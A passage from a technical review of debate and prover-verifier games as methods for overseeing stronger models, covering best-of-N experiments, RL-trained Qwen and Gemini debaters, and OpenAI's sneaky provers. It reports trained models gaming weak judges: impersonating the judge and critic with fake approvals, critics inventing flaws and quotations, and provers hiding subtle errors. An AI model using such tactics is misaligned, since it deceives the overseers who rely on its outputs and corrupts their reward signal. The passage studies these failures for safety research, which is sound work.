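Before running debate training, developers can get an idea of what it would reward by sampling many arguments from an untrained debater and keeping the ones that win. This best-of-N sampling selects only from what the starting model already writes, so it helps show which of a judge's errors a debater could exploit without moving far from its reference policy.

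### Picking the most persuasive speech

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Two debaters read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge couldn't read the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. Each debater wrote up to 32 versions of each speech, and GPT-4-Turbo, which also couldn't read the story, picked the most persuasive one. By the best-of-N formula, picking the best of 16 versions adds about 1.8 nats of KL divergence per speech, or 5.5 nats over three speeches.

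Debaters that won more often in a tournament also led the judge to more accurate verdicts when they debated copies of themselves. With best-of-16 debaters, GPT-4-Turbo as judge chose the correct answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%. Without any help, GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% and human judges 60%.

Optimization had the opposite effect on consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks it questions. As N grew, consultants with the wrong answer gained more than those with the right one, and the judge became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so searching for persuasive arguments had more room to improve the case for wrong ones. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, says that the judge in these consultancies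 believed the model about 90% of the time, which made it unusually easy to exploit.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found less benefit across nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. Their debater, Gemini Pro 1.5, wrote four versions of each speech and picked the one it considered most persuasive. This seemed to make it more persuasive than when it wrote only one version, but the judges' verdicts were no more accurate. They call the result a "mildly negative sign" for debate training. It may partly reflect their method, since the debater and the judge can differ on which speech is most persuasive, and best-of-4 sampling moves the debater only about 0.6 nats of KL divergence from the original model per speech.

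They also compared consultancies in which the consultant argued for the answer it believed with debates in which an opponent argued against that answer. The judge was much more likely to reject a wrong answer in debate than in consultancy, but somewhat less likely to accept a right one.

Both papers measure the accuracy of the judge's verdicts. Since users can skip the debate after training, the accuracy of the proposer's answer matters more. As Arcadia Alignment points out, a judge can help improve the answers without becoming more accurate, provided its scores are informative on average.

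### A tree of debates from one frozen model

Arcadia Alignment measured the proposer's accuracy in 2026. For each question, a debater model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged each debate by answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether the solution was correct. The proposer's win rate in a debate was the judge's probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

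The researchers work backward from the end of the debate. Without rebuttals, the calculation for one question has four steps:

1. For each solution, rank its 50 critiques by how far they lower the judge's score, and calculate how often a best-of-M critic would choose each one.
2. Average the judge's scores using those probabilities. The result is the solution's value against that critic.
3. Rank the 50 solutions by value, and calculate how often a best-of-N proposer would choose each one.
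4. Add up the probabilities of the correct solutions to get the proposer's accuracy.

With rebuttals, the calculation starts one level deeper, with a best-of-R choice among the 20 rebuttals to each critique.

The probabilities come from the exact best-of-N formula given earlier. At N = 1, every solution has a probability of 2%. At N = 10, the top solution has a probability of 18%, and the lower half of the pool has a total of 0.1%. N and M affect only these probabilities, so the researchers can reuse the same debates and strengthen the proposer and the critic separately.

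The target distribution would instead weight each solution by exp(value/β). Best-of-N need not differ much from this target just because the pool is limited. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that for d equally likely outputs whose rewards follow the logarithmic pattern described earlier, the divergence between best-of-N and the target distribution is approximately N/(8(N−2)d²). For N = 10 and d = 50, that is about 0.00006 nats. A judge's scores may follow a very different pattern.

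The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning turned off, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 were also tested as debaters, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemma4-12b as judges. The 28 questions came from programming contests (LiveCodeBench), puzzles about patterns in colored grids (ARC-AGI-1), and theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The researchers selected questions that Sonnet had answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts. Each question took about 52,500 calls to the debater, which cost roughly $500, plus $3 for the judge.

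### What critiques and rebuttals changed

On the ten LiveCodeBench problems, optimizing the proposer against the judge alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. The judge was rewarding programs that looked right but failed the tests. On the grid puzzles, the same optimization raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

With a single round of criticism, accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose instead of falling, and the proposer won less often. Criticism also reduced judge hacking on the Lean problems. Rebuttals raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and the grid puzzles. On Lean, they lowered accuracy but increased the proposer's win rate, probably because the proposer persuaded the judge to accept invalid proofs.

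Debates use more text than single answers, so the researchers also let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest debate contained. This raised accuracy in all three domains. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and the grid puzzles, but longer thinking did better on Lean. Even with longer thinking, accuracy fell as N increased in two of the domains, so the judge was still not safe to optimize against.

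*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* addresses this kind of decline by changing the selection rule to limit how far the chosen outputs can stray from the reference policy. It proves that performance then doesn't decline as N grows. A critic changes the scores instead of the selection rule.

Using the best of ten critiques instead of the critic's first attempt had almost no effect on the proposer's accuracy in any domain, and the same was true of rebuttals. On LiveCodeBench, a stronger critic made little difference or did slight harm without rebuttals. With rebuttals, it seemed to help a little, but the 95% confidence intervals were too wide to tell whether the benefit was real.

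The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Best-of-10 puts most of the weight on the top-ranked solutions, so a pool of 50 provides about as much information as nine or ten equally weighted solutions, and at best-of-20 only about as much as five. Selecting among critiques adds more noise, and each domain has only a few questions. Still, the general pattern held for other judges and debaters, and for 30 more questions drawn at random from those Sonnet sometimes got wrong. It also held on LiveCodeBench when the judge could reason before answering.

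### A critic that can or cannot find a counterexample

In one LiveCodeBench problem, a walker starts at the center of a tree with N arms of length M and moves at random. The program must calculate the expected number of moves until the walker has visited every point. The proposer guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1) because it matched the one sample answer the proposer checked.

Two critiques tested the formula on a tree with two arms of length one, where it gives 6. The weaker critique also got 6 but called the match accidental, and the judge scored the solution 0.59. The stronger critique got 4 and called the formula wrong, and the score dropped to zero.

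Both critiques contained calculation errors. The walker's first move reaches the end of one arm. Each attempt to reach the other end then takes two moves and succeeds half the time, which adds four moves on average, so the correct answer is 5. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails, but the judge accepted it despite its wrong number. A made-up counterexample to a correct solution might have convinced the judge just as easily.

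Arcadia Alignment found that optimizing the critic helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, where the stronger critiques were better at computing counterexamples. On another problem, optimization did harm, and even the best-of-10 critic couldn't produce a working counterexample. The flawed program there used a search method that can fail if costs rise before they fall. The example critique identified this weakness and tried a small case, but it miscalculated the costs as 9, 7 and 8, so it missed that the true costs (9, 10 and 8) do rise before they fall.

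How much selection helps depends on how often the starting model writes a convincing counterexample. Suppose a wrong solution scores 0.59 against an ordinary critique and zero against one with a counterexample, as in the first problem, and a correct solution always scores 0.55. The proposer favors the correct solution only if the wrong one's value falls below 0.55.

| Critiques with a counterexample | Wrong solution's value, average critic | Wrong solution's value, best-of-10 critic | Chance that a pool of 50 contains one |
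|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0% |
| 0.5% | 0.587 | 0.561 | 22% |
| 2% | 0.578 | 0.482 | 64% |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.206 | 99% |

If 10% of critiques contain a counterexample, the average critic already ranks the correct solution first. At 2%, only the optimized critic does, and at 0.5%, neither does. In this example, best-of-10 changes the order only if the rate is between about 0.7% and 6.8%, so critic optimization could matter on some problems while its effect disappears when averaged over all of them.

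This selection can also lower a correct solution's score. Suppose the correct solution starts at 0.65, but 3% of critiques contain a false counterexample that completely convinces the judge, and no critique refutes the wrong solution. The correct solution leads 0.63 to 0.59 against the average critic, but trails 0.48 to 0.59 against the best-of-10 critic. The prompts in this experiment forbade the critic from conceding that a solution was right, so every critique of a correct solution had to argue for something false.

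In a follow-up, Arcadia Alignment found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques raised accuracy considerably. Using the same critiques to find the most damaging one added little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. The example shows why the two methods can perform alike. When one critique in ten contains a counterexample, a sample of ten includes at least one 65% of the time. Both the average score and the lowest score put the correct solution first in those cases and fail to do so in the other 35%.

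This helps explain why an unoptimized critic did so well, since its scores in the main experiment were already averages over 50 critiques. Reinforcement learning also averages over critiques across many debates, because each debate gives the proposer a new critique. The result therefore suggests that training a proposer against a fixed critic could be worthwhile.

It is weaker evidence that training the critic would be pointless, because a best-of-N proposer's choice depends only on how the solutions rank. In the last row of the table, optimizing the critic widens the correct solution's lead from 0.019 to 0.344 but doesn't change the ranking, so the proposer makes the same choice. With a KL-penalized proposer, the size of the lead also matters. At β = 0.1, the smaller lead would multiply the odds of the correct solution over the wrong one by 1.2, and the larger lead would multiply them by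 31.

### Judge errors within two nats

Each best-of-10 choice adds at most 1.4 nats of KL divergence, and each best-of-20 choice at most 2.0. These amounts are small, so the errors that lowered accuracy on LiveCodeBench can't have been rare. Of the best-of-10 choices, 89% come from the ten solutions that the judge scores highest out of 50, so if accuracy falls, wrong programs must be overrepresented among those ten. Wrong programs were already common because the researchers had chosen questions on which Sonnet usually or often failed. The proposer could therefore mislead the judge just by making its usual mistakes, some of which the judge scored above correct answers.

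As with the common wrong answers in earlier examples, a KL penalty would do little to prevent these errors. Criticism can help because it changes which solutions the judge prefers. The experiment gives almost no evidence about rarer exploits, because a trick that appears in one in 1,000 solutions would be missing from 95% of the pools, and best-of-10 could raise its frequency to at most 1%.

Best-of-N reweights the starting model by construction, so these results don't confirm that reinforcement learning acts like conditioning. Testing that would require a comparison with trained debaters, and Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its method with full training runs.

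### Whether best-of-N can stand in for training

The group argues that success under best-of-N is necessary, though not sufficient, for debate training to work. Best-of-N uses about as many samples as a single step of reinforcement learning, and nobody trains for one step, but the group considers it informative because it directly shows which behavior the reward encourages, whereas a single training step changes the model's behavior only slightly. The optimization was strong enough to have a meaningful effect. Proposer win rates rose by more than 20 percentage points, and in some cases the proposer began to exploit the judge.

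Arcadia Alignment also relies on Gao and colleagues' finding that best-of-N and reinforcement learning produce similar curves when compared at equal proxy reward. It expects the slope of accuracy against win rate to carry over to training, but not the final accuracy, because reinforcement learning moves further along the curve. However, Gao and colleagues optimized one policy against a fixed reward model, and Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that the comparison is less clear with two players.

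The claim that a protocol must succeed under best-of-N to work under training seems too strong. Selection doesn't help a critic that almost never computes a counterexample, but training might teach it to calculate more reliably. The protocol could then fail under best-of-N but work after training. The section on reasoning models covers how far training can take a model beyond what could be sampled from it at the start.

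Best-of-N can also miss risks that come from training. It selects samples separately for each question, while a trained model carries what it learns from one question to the next. If some phrase makes the judge reject any solution, a trained critic could learn it once and use it on every question. Arcadia Alignment calls this "universal judge-hacking" and says its method can't detect it.

Training might also change other features of the experiment. Sonnet couldn't reason privately, so its critiques often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust the critique. A trained critic with space to reason privately could leave out these false starts. Developers could also improve the judge. These experiments used existing open models as judges, whereas Anthropic (2023) described a form of debate in which developers train the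 judge extensively on questions with known answers.

Khan and colleagues (2024) warn that their debaters' training encouraged honesty, so the results may not hold for deceptive models. Kenton and colleagues (2024) say that prompting models to debate gives little evidence about the equilibria that training would produce.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an early training result, agrees with the best-of-N work on reading questions. It found that training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that stronger models brought no significant improvement in consultancy, even with a better-calibrated judge. It is less clear whether training the critic as well as the proposer helps, and the next section covers experiments that trained both.

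## Debaters trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics

In 2026, two groups went beyond best-of-N selection and used reinforcement learning to update the weights of both debaters on mathematics problems with known answers. In both projects, the proposer became more accurate, while the critic learned to win with objections that were often empty. Neither group reports using a KL penalty, although the training method in an earlier debate experiment included a KL anchor.

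### A 2024 debater with a built-in anchor

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of outputs and a label for which one is better. The KL anchor comes from the formula for the target distribution, π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z.

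For two outputs to the same prompt, the Z terms cancel:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β log [π*(y₁) / π₀(y₁)] − β log [π*(y₂) / π₀(y₂)].

DPO assumes that a labeler prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ is the sigmoid function. It replaces π* with the trained policy and adjusts that policy until the right-hand side predicts the labels. A policy that fits every reward difference exactly is the target distribution, so the reference policy and β shape the result even though DPO never computes a KL penalty.

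The debate researchers had the judge's confidence in each side as well as labels. They set the preference probability to σ(γ × the difference in confidence), with γ = 7 and β = 0.5. At an exact fit, the difference between the two log-ratios is 7/0.5 = 14 times the difference in confidence. The target distribution therefore corresponds to a penalty coefficient of 0.07 on the judge's confidence, not 0.5. If one speech earns 10 percentage points more confidence than another, its probability relative to the other's is multiplied by four, whereas the reported β of 0.5 would suggest a factor of only 1.2.

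Training ran for two rounds, each starting from the same fine-tuned model. DPO anchors the debater to that model more loosely than an explicit KL penalty would. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two speeches' log-ratios, so both speeches in a pair can become less likely together. The researchers added a small term to the loss that raises the probability of the better speech.

The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that argued for assigned answers to reading questions. The trained debater beat its starting model 82.5% of the time and quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Consultants trained by the same method, with an effective coefficient of 0.05, quoted less and did not make the judge more accurate. Win rates under an untrained GPT-4o judge correlated with those under the original judge at 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants.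 The consultants had apparently learned to persuade one particular judge. Since debaters and consultants had similar anchors, the presence of an opponent explains this difference better than the anchor does.

The opponent's replies seem to have mattered little, though, since the judge was just as accurate when each side gave a single speech without replying to the other. The debaters also defended assigned answers, so the experiment couldn't measure whether training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

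### Qwen debaters and a critic that attacks everything

In a 2026 project that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau let the proposer choose its own answer. They trained Qwen3-30B on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. They used two judges, the weaker Llama 3.1 8B and a copy of Qwen that they did not train. They tested a protocol that ended after one critique and a longer one in which the proposer replied and the critic had the last word. For comparison, they also trained one proposer on the judge's verdicts without any critic, and another on the known answers.

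Proposer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate protocols ended with higher accuracy than the proposer without a critic and lower accuracy than the one trained on known answers. With the Qwen judge, all four runs ended with similar accuracy. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could help little. These results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on those for the proposer without a critic.

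Meanwhile, in the longer protocol with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotive language, and to approve a solution in its first turn and then call it incorrect in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics worked more slowly on the Qwen judge. Wells and colleagues attribute this to the rules, which reward the critic for every rejection and let it speak last. They suggest a large penalty when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

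The proposer could keep improving because it learns from differences in reward. The algorithm compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn more reward on average.

With a KL penalty, the same attacks would do more damage to the proposer. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 60% of the time and β is 0.1. If the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, the target distribution is correct 99.8% of the time. If a harsh critic lowers those acceptance rates to 10% and 2%, the target distribution is correct only 77% of the time. The critic has cut the extra reward for a correct solution from 0.6 to 0.08, so the penalty keeps the proposer closer to its starting accuracy.

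### Gemini debaters and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wanted a starting model with more room to improve. They think the other group limited Qwen's reasoning to 768 tokens because Qwen had nearly mastered that group's problems. Their own problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The debaters share one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The debaters' model starts slightly below that accuracy and soon exceeds it.

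Both debaters reason privately. The judge sees only their visible text and must decide whether the proposer's final answer is correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning. For each problem, the program picks one turn of the debate to train. The model writes the earlier turns once and then several versions of the chosen turn, and the algorithm compares their rewards. About half of each batch therefore trains the proposer and half trains the critic. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its single-player value to keep the two-player training stable.

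The table gives the highest accuracy on held-out problems for each source of reward.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge, after a critique | 74.7% | 4 |
| Answer checker | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They consider what happened after the peak more important: accuracy fell without a critic but held steady with one. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that depends on stopping at the peak is of little use.

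They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)].

TP and FP count the correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the wrong and correct ones that it rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.73. If the proposer becomes more persuasive and the judge now accepts 74 correct and 20 wrong solutions, the MCC drops to 0.34. The proposer's reward has risen from 75% to 94%, although its answers are no better. In the real runs, the MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

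The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, a critique improved accuracy, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer raised it almost to the level the stronger judge reached with a critique alone. Rebuttals did not help the stronger judge. Two attempted fixes without a critic did worse than the unchanged proposer and judge. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the proposer learned to fool it faster. When the proposer had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

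### How each side fooled the judge

Without a critic, the proposer learned to add comments to its solutions written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

In one example, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 is done by lunchtime, and the problem is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer counted the ways letters 1 to 7 could remain and answered 2⁷ = 128, but the correct answer is 704. It had assumed that letter 9 is always typed next, when that letter can arrive at any point in the afternoon or may already be finished. After its answer, the proposer wrote imaginary reviews in which the critic and judge both approved, and added "Easy win." The judge accepted the solution.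 During training, the judge's visible assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

A trick like this works on any problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question. Two other results fit that explanation. The gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones stayed smaller when the rewards came from the judge than when they came from the answer checker. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the proposer without a critic learned to persuade the judge faster. Using such a general trick is the "universal judge-hacking" that Arcadia Alignment said its best-of-N method couldn't detect.

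With a critic present, the proposer no longer used most of these tricks late in training, though it still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic often conceded at first but rarely by the end. Some of its objections correctly identified steps the proposer had skipped, while others were quibbles, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. According to Kenton and colleagues, it also wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that solutions contained an "irrefutable flaw". With the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the proposer's solution.

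In preliminary runs without a word limit for the critic, critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a deduction from the reward for any excess, prevented this. At 150 words the critic still sometimes dominated, but accuracy held. A KL penalty might not have worked as well, because if the starting model often writes long critiques, always writing them adds little to the penalty. A word limit works however common long critiques are, but it also leaves the critic little space to explain a subtle error.

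The collapse contrasts with the Qwen runs, where accuracy rose despite a hostile critic. A likely reason for the difference is that a critic can win so often that the proposer has nothing left to learn from. If the judge has a 1% chance of accepting a correct solution on each of its eight votes, it rejects the solution all eight times in 92% of debates. The correct solution then earns a reward of zero, the same as a wrong one.

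Kenton and colleagues don't require the critic to be honest, because only the proposer's first answer is meant for users. They compare the critic to an attorney who argues one side as hard as possible, and they accept that it may lie. But they count the shouting and bluffing among the main drawbacks of their results. A judge that can't recognize a false criticism will also reject correct solutions, and limiting the critic may suppress some true criticisms too.

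### Where training starts and what the game rewards

Wells and colleagues separate the initialization of a debate from its dynamics. The initialization is the debaters' starting weights and prompts, which determine how they behave at first. The dynamics come from the order of turns, what each participant can see and how the judge decides. In their view, the dynamics determine which equilibria exist and the general course of training, while the initialization influences which equilibrium training reaches. They concentrate on the dynamics because they guess that the effect of initialization may "wash out" as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. They call this a loose framing and expect the starting point to matter most in small experiments.

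Whether the starting model's influence lasts depends on the KL penalty. With the penalty, a two-player, zero-sum debate has only one equilibrium, as explained in the section on Diplomacy. If training converges to it, the starting weights no longer affect the result. The reference policy and the prompts still do, because both remain part of the objective. Without a penalty, the starting model can affect the result only through the path of training, by determining which arguments the debaters try early and which equilibrium they approach.

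The Gemini runs provide one small test of the guess. Critics were prompted either to give honest confirmation or to make the strongest attack. These prompts probably put bad-faith attacks at different distances from the reference policy. By the end of training, critics with either prompt quibbled and attacked in the same way.

To find out whether the players had stopped learning, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from different points in training against each other. The critic stopped making consistent progress after about 25% of training and the proposer after about 40%, and the matches showed no clear sign of the cycling that Irving and colleagues feared. This suggests that the game had roughly settled, but every run began from the same model, so the results don't show whether starting from a different model would have led to the same outcome.

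Kenton and colleagues do rely on the starting model in one respect, since they assume that the debaters aren't yet so misaligned that they would cooperate to deceive the judge. Debaters that did cooperate could agree on a false answer and never produce the criticism that training needs to reward. More compute wouldn't necessarily correct this.

### Debaters with instructions to be wrong

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues changed the proposer's starting behavior with a prompt that told it to solve each problem in private and then present a convincing solution with one subtle mistake and a wrong final answer. They kept the reward the same. Accuracy started much lower, but in each protocol it reached about the same peak as with the ordinary prompt. By late in training, the proposer was ignoring the instruction and just solving the problems.

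In one condition, where a proposer faced the weakened judge without a critic, the paper estimates that learning to disregard the prompt took about 20% of the training steps. After that, the proposer mostly learned to fool the judge, though more slowly than one that had started with the normal prompt. Kenton and colleagues think this was because its rewards were already high by then, which left less to gain.

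They suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. If so, reward overrode a starting behavior that was losing. With the weakened judge, the researchers also told some critics to mislead it by attacking correct solutions and defending wrong ones. Attacking a correct solution earns the critic reward whenever the judge believes the attack, so this dishonesty could win, and training didn't remove it. These critics kept inventing arithmetic errors that the judge believed. The proposer's accuracy still rose about as much as it did against critics with the normal prompt.

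An instruction also changes a model only mildly, because it leaves the weights alone and so preserves everything the model learned about solving problems correctly. Early in training the proposer sometimes revealed its instruction with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", so correct answers were probably not very rare even under the misleading prompt. Raising the prompted model's accuracy to 75% takes at least 1.2 nats of KL divergence if it starts at 10%, but at least 6.3 nats if it starts at 1 in 10,000, and in that case training might run for a long time without producing a correct solution to reinforce. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that when earlier training had built an unwanted behavior into a debater's weights, reinforcement learning removed it only slowly, even with a perfect judge.

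### How far the policies may have moved

Kenton and colleagues describe their training method only as a proprietary reinforcement learning algorithm. Their paper mentions no KL penalty and reports no KL divergence. Wells and colleagues used a standard policy-gradient method, which makes outputs with above-average reward more likely, and they don't report a penalty or a divergence either. We therefore don't know how far these debaters moved from their starting model.

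If we assume how common the impersonation habit was at the start, we can calculate a rough lower bound on the KL divergence from the starting model. By the formula for raising a strategy's frequency, going from one solution in 10,000 to 90% of solutions requires about 8 nats. Starting from one in a million requires 12.1 nats, and from one in a hundred only 3.8. A starting rate of one in a hundred is plausible because the proposer's prompt mentions both a judge and an opponent named Bob who will look for errors, which might sometimes lead the model to write what they would say. Any other change in the solutions adds to the total.

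The gain in accuracy could have required much less KL divergence than the trick did. Going from 66% to 77% correct takes at least 0.03 nats on average. The real figure is surely higher, since the model had to change its reasoning on particular problems, some of which may have been almost impossible for it at first. Even so, a KL limit might have suppressed the trick and still left room for better mathematics.

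Suppose that impersonating the judge raised the proposer's share of the votes by 25 percentage points. If this trick initially appeared in one in 10,000 solutions, β would have to be about 0.022 for the target distribution to use it 90% of the time. At β = 0.1, the trick would appear in only 0.12% of solutions, or in 11% if it had started at one in a hundred. A moderate penalty might therefore have delayed the failure of the runs without a critic, especially if the trick was rare at first. Neither group compared debate with such a penalty. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working better than constraints on the optimizer as models improve, because a more capable model also makes a more capable critic.

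### Frozen and trained critics

In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, adding an ordinary critic helped on some tasks, but optimizing that critic added almost nothing. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the proposer and critic together, because in their preliminary runs with frozen critics, the proposer did no better than without a critic, and sometimes worse. They give no figures for these runs, and Arcadia Alignment's error bars were wide enough to hide a modest benefit from optimizing the critic, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks.

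Part of it may come from the models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested untrained critics on programming and logic problems with five pairings of models. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and had no effect in the other two. The judge's ability didn't predict the result. Arcadia Alignment's critic was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was probably much stronger than its open-weight judges. The Gemini policy began slightly below its judge at solving the problems, so a critic frozen at that level might not have improved the judge's verdicts. However, the frozen critics in those preliminary runs were separate models reached through an API, and the paper doesn't report how good they were.

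The critics' instructions also differed. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede, so even the unoptimized version kept arguing against solutions. The Gemini critic conceded often before training. If a frozen critic did the same, it would have let many wrong solutions pass.

A full training run also optimizes for longer than best-of-N. Over thousands of debates, the proposer can learn what a frozen critic never notices and then use that everywhere, which a best-of-N proposer cannot do. A critic that trains alongside the proposer has a chance to respond. This would explain why training the critic matters in long runs but makes no visible difference under best-of-N. Testing the explanation would require running both methods with the same models and problems, with the frozen critic taken from the start of the training run. Wells and colleagues also list a fixed critic among the comparisons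 they still want to make.

To check how much better their critic could become, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, with access to the true answers. The critic became reasonably good at labeling solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so. It improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or rarely changed. The critic could therefore recognize many errors that it struggled to make the judge accept.

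## Provers trained to convince a weaker verifier

In both mathematics projects, the judge stayed fixed while the debaters learned to exploit it. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained a new verifier each round on wrong solutions that earlier verifiers had accepted. In the Bayesian reading, their prover starts each round from the same prior but is conditioned on different evidence.

### One model in two roles

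The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Both models had some extra training on mathematical text, including human-written derivations, but little other fine-tuning. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and from 100,000 similar problems that ChatGPT wrote. The prover trained on half of them and the verifier on the other half.

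A single network plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover. In the sneaky role, it is prompted to write a solution with a subtle flaw that changes the answer. Each round begins with a fresh verifier, trained on examples from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.

PPO then trains the prover against this verifier. For each problem, the program averages the verifier's scores over a batch of solutions. Any solution that scores below the average gets a reward of −1, whether or not it is correct. A solution that scores above the average gets a reward equal to its score minus the average if it fits the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one), and the negative of that difference if it doesn't.

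Kirchner and colleagues used a small KL penalty with the default coefficient from ChatGPT's training, but they don't give its value. The reference policy is the model lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text. No weights carry over between rounds, so each round's prover starts from the reference policy. Evidence therefore doesn't accumulate in the prover, and a trick from an earlier round remains only in the verifier's training examples.

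### Accuracy and human checking

For comparison, the researchers trained another prover for correctness alone, with the same KL coefficient. Its accuracy rose well above the starting model's, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected about 16,000 judgments. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. They judged the final helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the starting model's. Both trained provers had the same KL coefficient, so the difference in readability must have come from the reward, and a small penalty for moving away from a model that wrote clearly wasn't enough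 to keep the writing clear.

The helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as a model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model, which would mean that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

### Why the sneaky prover fell behind

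In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions eventually scored at least as high with the verifier as the helpful prover's correct ones. Those solutions, labeled as wrong, then became training examples for the next verifier, so the same trick no longer worked. The sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find a new one, and in the later rounds it struggled to write wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

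The remaining errors also became harder to see. In one solution from the first round, the sneaky prover adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts to get 33. In a later solution about buying paint, its only mistake is dividing 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the customers buy four gallons instead of three. In a pilot study, ten contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as the rounds went on. That result is weaker than the one for helpful solutions because the sample was so small and the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their judgments.

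The helpful and sneaky provers share weights, which could have slowed the sneaky prover down. To check this, Kirchner and colleagues used three different rewards to train separate provers only to fool each round's verifier. After its first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all three kinds of attack for at least 8,000 training steps. Against a verifier with a thousandth of the compute, two of the three kept succeeding until round 4. The verifiers had therefore become more robust, though the team tested only three kinds of attack. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a stricter standard in work on Self-Proving Models, where a verifier specified by hand must be sound against every possible prover.

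### What each role costs in KL

The helpful prover is the model conditioned on its output being convincing and correct, and the sneaky prover is the same model conditioned on its output being convincing and wrong. As before, conditioning on an event of probability P gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the original model is log(1/P) nats.

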